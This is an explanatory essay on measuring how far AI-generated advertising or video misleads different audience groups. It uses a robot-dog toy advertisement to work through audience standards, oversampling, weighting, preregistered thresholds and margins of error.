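Suppose 31% of 10,000 simulated buyers believe the robot dog climbs stairs. The evaluator also surveys 200 real buyers and simulates the same 200. In the survey 18% believe it, and in the simulation 30% do. The simulation overestimates belief by 12 percentage points in this group, so the corrected rate is 31% − 12% = 19%. The correction works if the 200 real buyers are a random sample of the relevant population and the 10,000 simulated buyers represent the same population.

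The correction removes the model's average error, but so far it has only slightly reduced the number of human participants needed. In one study, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. Another study found gains of up to 14%, which would make 200 real buyers about as informative as 228. The evaluator also needs enough people from each group to correct that group's results, so simulation is hardest to justify for the groups where it would save the most effort. For example, none of the detection experiments discussed earlier tested anyone aged 11 to 17, so they offer no human results for checking a simulated fourteen-year-old.

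## How should an evaluation choose its audience and test it?

An evaluator can judge content by its effect on the average member of the audience, a reasonable member, the most vulnerable group likely to see it, or every group separately. The last option provides the most information, and the other three work better as rules for turning that information into a verdict. The best rule depends on what happens to content that fails, because a mistaken ban does much more harm than an unnecessary label.

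### The average member

The main advantage of this standard is predictability. The toy shop can show its robot-dog video to a dozen ordinary customers and get a fair idea of how the typical viewer will understand it, but it can't anticipate every unusual viewer. The standard also lets most people keep content that only a few misunderstand.

The closest equivalent in a survey is a majority rule, under which content is deceptive if it misleads more than half its audience. This rule would let the shop mislead 49 of every 100 viewers, even if those 49 included nearly every child who saw the video.

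Evaluators can assume an average user without meaning to. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had another language model rate the safety of the same answers from 1 to 7, both for a generic user and for users with specific profiles written by health and finance professionals. For the most vulnerable users, who had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation, the typical rating fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe). For the least vulnerable, it stayed about the same or rose slightly.

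The study measured the safety of advice, not deception, and the researchers did not formally check the judge's ratings against human ratings. A judge that reads about somebody's debts may lower its rating simply because the profile mentions risks. Still, rating the advice for a generic user hid which people it looked most dangerous for. Including as many as five facts about the user in the question did not fully close the gap.

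Defenders of the average-member standard can reply that it adapts to the audience. If the shop advertises between cartoons, the average child replaces the average adult, as in EU consumer law. This works well when content has one obvious audience, but less well when people of all ages see the same video.

### The reasonable member

A standard based on the reasonable member of the audience disregards misreadings that people ought to have avoided. This protects publishers from outlandish interpretations and gives satirists more room, since almost any parody will fool somebody. It also avoids the paternalism of withholding content from everyone because a few people were careless.

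Carelessness is difficult to measure. An evaluator who excluded careless respondents could reduce almost any deception rate to zero, because being fooled would look like evidence of carelessness.

A more practical method is to survey everyone and judge the misreadings instead of the people. Before the survey, the evaluator lists the misreadings that count. For the robot-dog video, "the toy can climb stairs" would count, because the video shows the toy doing that. "The toy is alive" might not, at least for adults. The FTC's treatment of unreasonable interpretations lends some support to this method, although the agency doesn't prescribe such a list. Writing the list still requires judgement, but other people can read it and object, and the evaluator can't change it after finding out who was fooled.

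### The most vulnerable foreseeable group

Content can mislead nearly everyone in a vulnerable group and still have a low overall deception rate because the group is small. Judging the content by that group's perception avoids this problem. It also places the burden on the publisher, who can often correct a false impression easily, whereas a six-year-old can't gain an adult's understanding by paying more attention. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) come close to this approach for deepfakes, since misleading part of the foreseeable audience may be enough.

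However, an evaluator who applies the standard strictly can keep subdividing the audience until some tiny group has a deception rate of 100%. For example, they could separate six-year-olds from older children, then pick out the six-year-olds who have never owned a pet. Nearly all realistic synthetic content would then need a label, and people who see labels everywhere may stop reading them. Satirists would suffer more than advertisers, because a prominent label can ruin a joke but rarely ruins a product demonstration. The standard can also be condescending, since some people in their seventies are very good at spotting AI and may resent a rule that treats them as easy to fool.

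Most of these objections are stronger against bans than against labels. A label leaves the decision to the viewer, so it is hardly paternalistic. An evaluator can also limit over-labelling by considering only groups that are foreseeable, reasonably large and defined before the test. The objection about satire is harder to answer. If a law applied this standard to political parody, comedians would have to label every joke that some small group of voters missed, even if most people got it at once. A legislature that wants to regulate parody should therefore probably choose a less protective standard.

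### The full distribution

The remaining option is to publish the deception rate for each group and how much people within it vary, because averages hide large differences. In Xue and colleagues' study of everyday videos, individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%, although some of that range is due to luck.

Pasternak and colleagues point out that a fraudster could exploit differences between groups. Someone trying to deceive a deaf person would need convincing mouth movements but not a convincing voice. A deception rate for the general public is very weak evidence of how well that would work.

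A regulator who has a separate rate for each group must still decide whether the toy shop may run its advertisement. If an evaluator publishes twelve different rates, each side will quote the one it prefers. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 groups, none of which the content misleads, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to be misled.

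An evaluator can largely solve these problems by naming the groups and the decision rule before collecting any data. If the evaluator publishes the figures and not only the word "deceptive", people who dislike the rule can apply their own. This approach seems better than relying on any single viewer, but it is more expensive because each group needs enough respondents.

### What if careful viewers are fooled too?

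Better generators could make the choice of audience matter less. Suppose today's robot-dog video convinces 10% of general adults and 30% of older viewers that a camera filmed it. If a video fails when it convinces more than 15% of the chosen audience, the result depends on which group the evaluator chooses. If next year's version convinces 90% and 95%, it fails with either group. Almost every other realistic AI video would fail too, including accurate and harmless ones, so the test would no longer separate content that needs attention from content that doesn't.

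A court that uses a hypothetical viewer could make the opposite mistake by deciding that, because everyone now knows footage can be artificial, a careful person never relies on it. The court would then find no video deceptive about its origin, even if the video fooled many people.

The evidence suggests that fakes are becoming harder to recognise, but not uniformly. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), twenty reviewers recognised 68.6% of AI videos from open-source generators but only 52.9% of those from closed-source ones. All twenty did better on the open-source videos. They could answer "uncertain", so a score near 50% does not mean they were guessing. Tan and colleagues cite a study by Högemann and colleagues in which people recognised substantially fewer images from more advanced models. But when Guo and colleagues tested fake faces,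 those from the oldest generator were the hardest to recognise.

If the trend continues, evaluators will learn less by asking whether viewers noticed the AI. They can still learn a lot by asking what viewers believe about the world, because people also differ in what they know. Even if the robot-dog video were flawless, a robotics hobbyist might realise that a toy with such short legs could never climb a stair, while a grandparent with excellent eyesight might not.

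What counts as reasonable care may also have to change. If looking closely no longer reveals fakes, careful people will have to check who posted a video and whether anyone else confirms it. Pasternak and colleagues recommend teaching people to make these checks rather than to look for the flaws of particular generators. A reasonable-viewer standard should require more care when more is at stake. It is reasonable to expect these checks from someone about to transfer their savings to a stranger, but not from someone watching a toy advertisement.

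Viewers may also help one another. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines a Reddit forum whose members work out together whether something is AI-generated, and suggests that communities may be able to tell when individuals cannot. An evaluator who shows a video without its comments could therefore overestimate how many people it would fool on a social network. But comments can also mislead, and the first viewers see the video before anyone has commented.

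### Start with the decision

The evaluator's first step is to identify the decision the result will inform. The table lists a suggested audience for each decision, based on the drawbacks of each standard rather than on a published rule. If a law specifies the audience, an evaluator testing compliance with it has to use that audience.

| Decision | Whose errors should count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
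| Whether an advertisement needs a label or correction | Any sizeable foreseeable group | A label costs most viewers little |
| Whether to ban an advertisement | The whole audience and any targeted group, but only for reasonable misreadings | A ban also affects people who understood it |
| Whether to restrict political satire | The whole audience, with a high threshold | Almost any joke will fool somebody |
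| Whether to release a chatbot | Every sizeable foreseeable group | An average can hide serious harm to a few users |

The next step is to describe the audience the publisher intends to reach and the audience it can foresee reaching. The toy shop could use viewing figures for its earlier videos, the places where it has bought advertising, and the comments people leave. It should list the groups in the audience and estimate each group's share, because the overall deception rate depends on both.

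In *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025) explain to American judges that a survey can't show how people it left out would have responded. They cite a dispute between two restaurant chains in which a survey included no women, who made up nearly a third of one chain's customers. The judge considered the method "patently flawed". An evaluator who tests a family advertisement only on adults makes a similar mistake.

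The evaluator then chooses the false belief to measure. Asking whether people trust the video is not enough, because they may doubt it and still learn from it. *Is Seeing Believing?* found that synthetic faces and voices made an educational video about viruses less credible, but people learned about as much from it. That lesson was accurate, but viewers who doubted a false one might still have remembered it. Abdulhai and colleagues likewise argue that a test of deception should measure the listener's beliefs. For the robot-dog video, the most useful belief to test is that the toy can climb stairs, because that belief is false and likely to affect whether people buy the toy. An evaluator who also tests whether viewers think a camera filmed the dog should report that result separately.

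### Sample each group

A simple random sample includes few people from small groups. Diamond and colleagues explain that a surveyor can recruit more people from a small group to get a separate estimate for it. The surveyor must then weight the answers when calculating a figure for the whole population, so that the extra respondents don't distort it.

Recruiting whoever is available online is cheaper, and Diamond and colleagues accept such samples for many experiments that compare randomly assigned groups. They warn, however, that these samples can bias the result if they leave out people who would react differently. Age made a considerable difference in several of the experiments on synthetic media, so an evaluator with an audience of mixed ages should not rely on a sample of mostly young adults.

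The people tested also need to resemble the audience in more than age. Diamond and colleagues give the example of a survey about running shoes at running events, where people would probably know more about the brands than other buyers do. Similarly, people over 70 who belong to an online survey panel have probably seen more AI-generated video than those who rarely use the internet. Testing a video on such a panel could therefore understate how deceptive it is to older viewers.

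Self-assessed skill is a poor way to define groups. Xue and colleagues found that people who rated their AI literacy higher, or used AI more, tended to be more overconfident about recognising AI video. An evaluator who wants to study inexperienced viewers should ask what they have used or seen, or give them a short test.

Recruiting hard-to-reach groups takes time and money. Pasternak and colleagues needed ten months to recruit 80 people, 49 of whom were deaf or hard of hearing, and raised the payment from $25 to $50 because the lower amount attracted too few. They treat comparisons between their smallest groups, of 15 to 17 people, as exploratory. An evaluator with little money could also treat small-group comparisons as exploratory, or study fewer groups with larger samples. Simulated viewers can help draft the questions but tend to be least reliable for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

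An evaluator testing a video generator rather than a single advertisement has to sample videos as well as people. In *Synthetic Realities*, participants often mistook nature clips for AI-generated ones and did better with historical scenes and film. A generator could therefore look more or less deceptive depending on which subjects the evaluator chose.

### Ask without giving the purpose away

Where possible, participants should watch the content before they learn what the test is about. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), a study of 40 people's eye movements, treats normal viewing and judging whether a video is real as separate tasks. An evaluator could show the robot-dog video among several ordinary advertisements, ask what the toy can do, and only then ask whether AI made the video.

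This order also fits the advice of Diamond and colleagues, who find that answers are less likely to depend on question order when general questions come before specific ones. They say that standard practice in legal surveys is to keep respondents and interviewers unaware of the survey's sponsor and purpose whenever possible. People who know that a rival toymaker is paying for the survey may look harder for something wrong with the video.

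Each group also has to understand the questions. Diamond and colleagues advise against asking very young children about sponsorship or licensing, because these ideas are foreign to them. A six-year-old may likewise not understand "generated by AI" but could still answer "Can this toy go up the stairs by itself?" A pretest, usually with 25 to 75 people, can reveal confusing questions before the main survey. Ideally, it would include people from every group, since a question that is clear to a parent may confuse a child.

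The evaluator also needs a control version of the content to calculate the net deception rate. Diamond and colleagues add that more than one control is sometimes useful. The toy shop could test a video without the staircase, and also the original video with a spoken statement that the real toy can't climb stairs. If few people still believed that it could, the shop would have found a cheap way to correct the advertisement.

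Hiding the purpose of a test temporarily deceives participants, so the evaluator should tell them the truth afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm. They ended their manipulation experiments with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood. Children in the robot-dog study should at least try the real toy before going home.

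### Fix the threshold beforehand

An evaluator who sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose the verdict. *Is Seeing Believing?* reports three experiments, all preregistered, meaning that the hypotheses and analysis plans were recorded in advance. An evaluator of deception should also record the threshold, the groups and the treatment of "don't know" answers in advance. The treatment of "don't know" answers can matter a lot because, according to Diamond and colleagues, offering "don't know" as an explicit option commonly increases the share of people who choose it by 20% to 25%.

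No threshold in these sources suits every case. For ordinary advertising, the 10% to 15% that American tribunals have sometimes accepted is a sensible starting point. The evaluator should choose a lower figure if the mistake could injure someone, and a higher one if the remedy would restrict political speech.

The plan should also cover inconclusive results. A regulator who has to prove that content is deceptive should show that the whole confidence interval is above the threshold, and a publisher who has to prove that it isn't should show that the whole interval is below. If the interval includes the threshold, whoever has the burden of proof loses.

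### A worked example

Suppose the toy shop expects 80% of its viewers to be general adults, 15% to be over 70 and 5% to be children. The real toy can't climb stairs. The table gives invented figures for how many people in each group say it can.

| Group | Share of audience | After the video | After the control | Net deception rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General adults | 80% | 12% | 4% | 8% |
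| People over 70 | 15% | 38% | 8% | 30% |
| Children | 5% | 70% | 10% | 60% |

To find the overall rate, the evaluator multiplies each group's net rate by its share of the audience and adds up the results:

(0.80 × 8%) + (0.15 × 30%) + (0.05 × 60%) = 6.4% + 4.5% + 3.0% = 13.9%

The same figure leads to different verdicts under different rules:

| Content is deceptive if it misleads | Rate that counts | Verdict |
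|---|---|---|
| More than half the whole audience | 13.9% | Not deceptive |
| At least 15% of the whole audience | 13.9% | Not deceptive |
| At least 10% of the whole audience | 13.9% | Deceptive |
| At least 15% of any foreseeable group | 30% of people over 70 and 60% of children | Deceptive |

The verdict also depends on how accurately the shop has described its audience. If children made up 8% of viewers instead of 5%, and general adults 77%, the overall rate would be 15.5%. The video would fail the 15% test even though no individual had become easier to fool.

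Among 100,000 viewers, the video would mislead 6,400 general adults, 4,500 people over 70 and 3,000 children. General adults are the least likely to be misled, but they account for the most victims because there are so many of them. An evaluator who considered only the most vulnerable group would overlook more than three-quarters of the people misled.

Now suppose the evaluator surveys a random sample of 400 viewers. It will contain about 320 general adults, 60 people over 70 and only 20 children. Even if all 20 children watched the advertisement and the evaluator already knew the control rate exactly, the 70% measured after the video would still be uncertain. The 95% margin of error for that figure, and therefore for the net rate, would be:

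1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.20, or 20 percentage points

The children's true net rate could therefore plausibly be between 40% and 80%. That is enough to show that the video misleads more than 15% of children, but not whether it misleads most of them. If half the sample watched the control instead, each group would have only ten children, and the margin of error would grow to about 34 points.

A sample of 400 can be adequate for a whole population. In an example from Diamond and colleagues, 20% of 400 sampled dentists confuse one toothpaste brand with another, with a margin of error of 4 points. That margin applies to dentists in general, not to a small group among them.

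The evaluator therefore needs to oversample children. One option is to recruit 400 people from each group, 1,200 in total, and show half of each group the advertisement and half the control. A random sample would need about 8,000 viewers to include 400 children. With equal groups, the margins are about 5 points for general adults and 8 points for each of the other two groups.

The three rates then need weighting. A simple average would be 32.7%, because it would count children as a third of the audience instead of a twentieth. With the correct weights, the overall rate is again 13.9%, with a margin of 4.4 points. A random sample of 800, also split equally between the advertisement and the control, would have given about the same overall margin. The extra 400 people mainly make the results for the two smaller groups more precise.

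The overall interval runs from 9.5% to 18.3%, so it includes both the 10% and 15% thresholds. A regulator who had to prove that the video misled more than 10% of viewers would narrowly fail. The shop would also fail if it had to prove that the video misled fewer than 15%. If the true rate were 13.9%, showing that it was below 15% would take a random sample of about 12,700 people, which is hardly worthwhile for a toy advertisement. Diamond and colleagues advise judging a survey's accuracy by the precision that the decision requires. In this case, the evaluator can report that the overall result is inconclusive.

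The results for the smaller groups are much clearer. The interval for people over 70 runs from about 22% to 38%, and the one for children from about 52% to 68%, so both intervals are well above 15%. If the evaluator is deciding whether the advertisement needs a correction, they already have enough evidence to recommend one.

The published results should give the number of people behind every percentage, the exact questions, and the reasons for excluding anyone, as Diamond and colleagues recommend. They also advise disclosing whether respondents had taken part in similar surveys before, because experienced participants may answer differently. For synthetic media, it makes sense to add the generator's name and the test date, since a newer system might fool more people.

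An "AI-generated" label would not correct the belief that the toy climbs stairs. The shop should instead remove the staircase or have a narrator say that the toy works only on flat floors, which would also reach children who can't read. It should then test the new version on all three groups.
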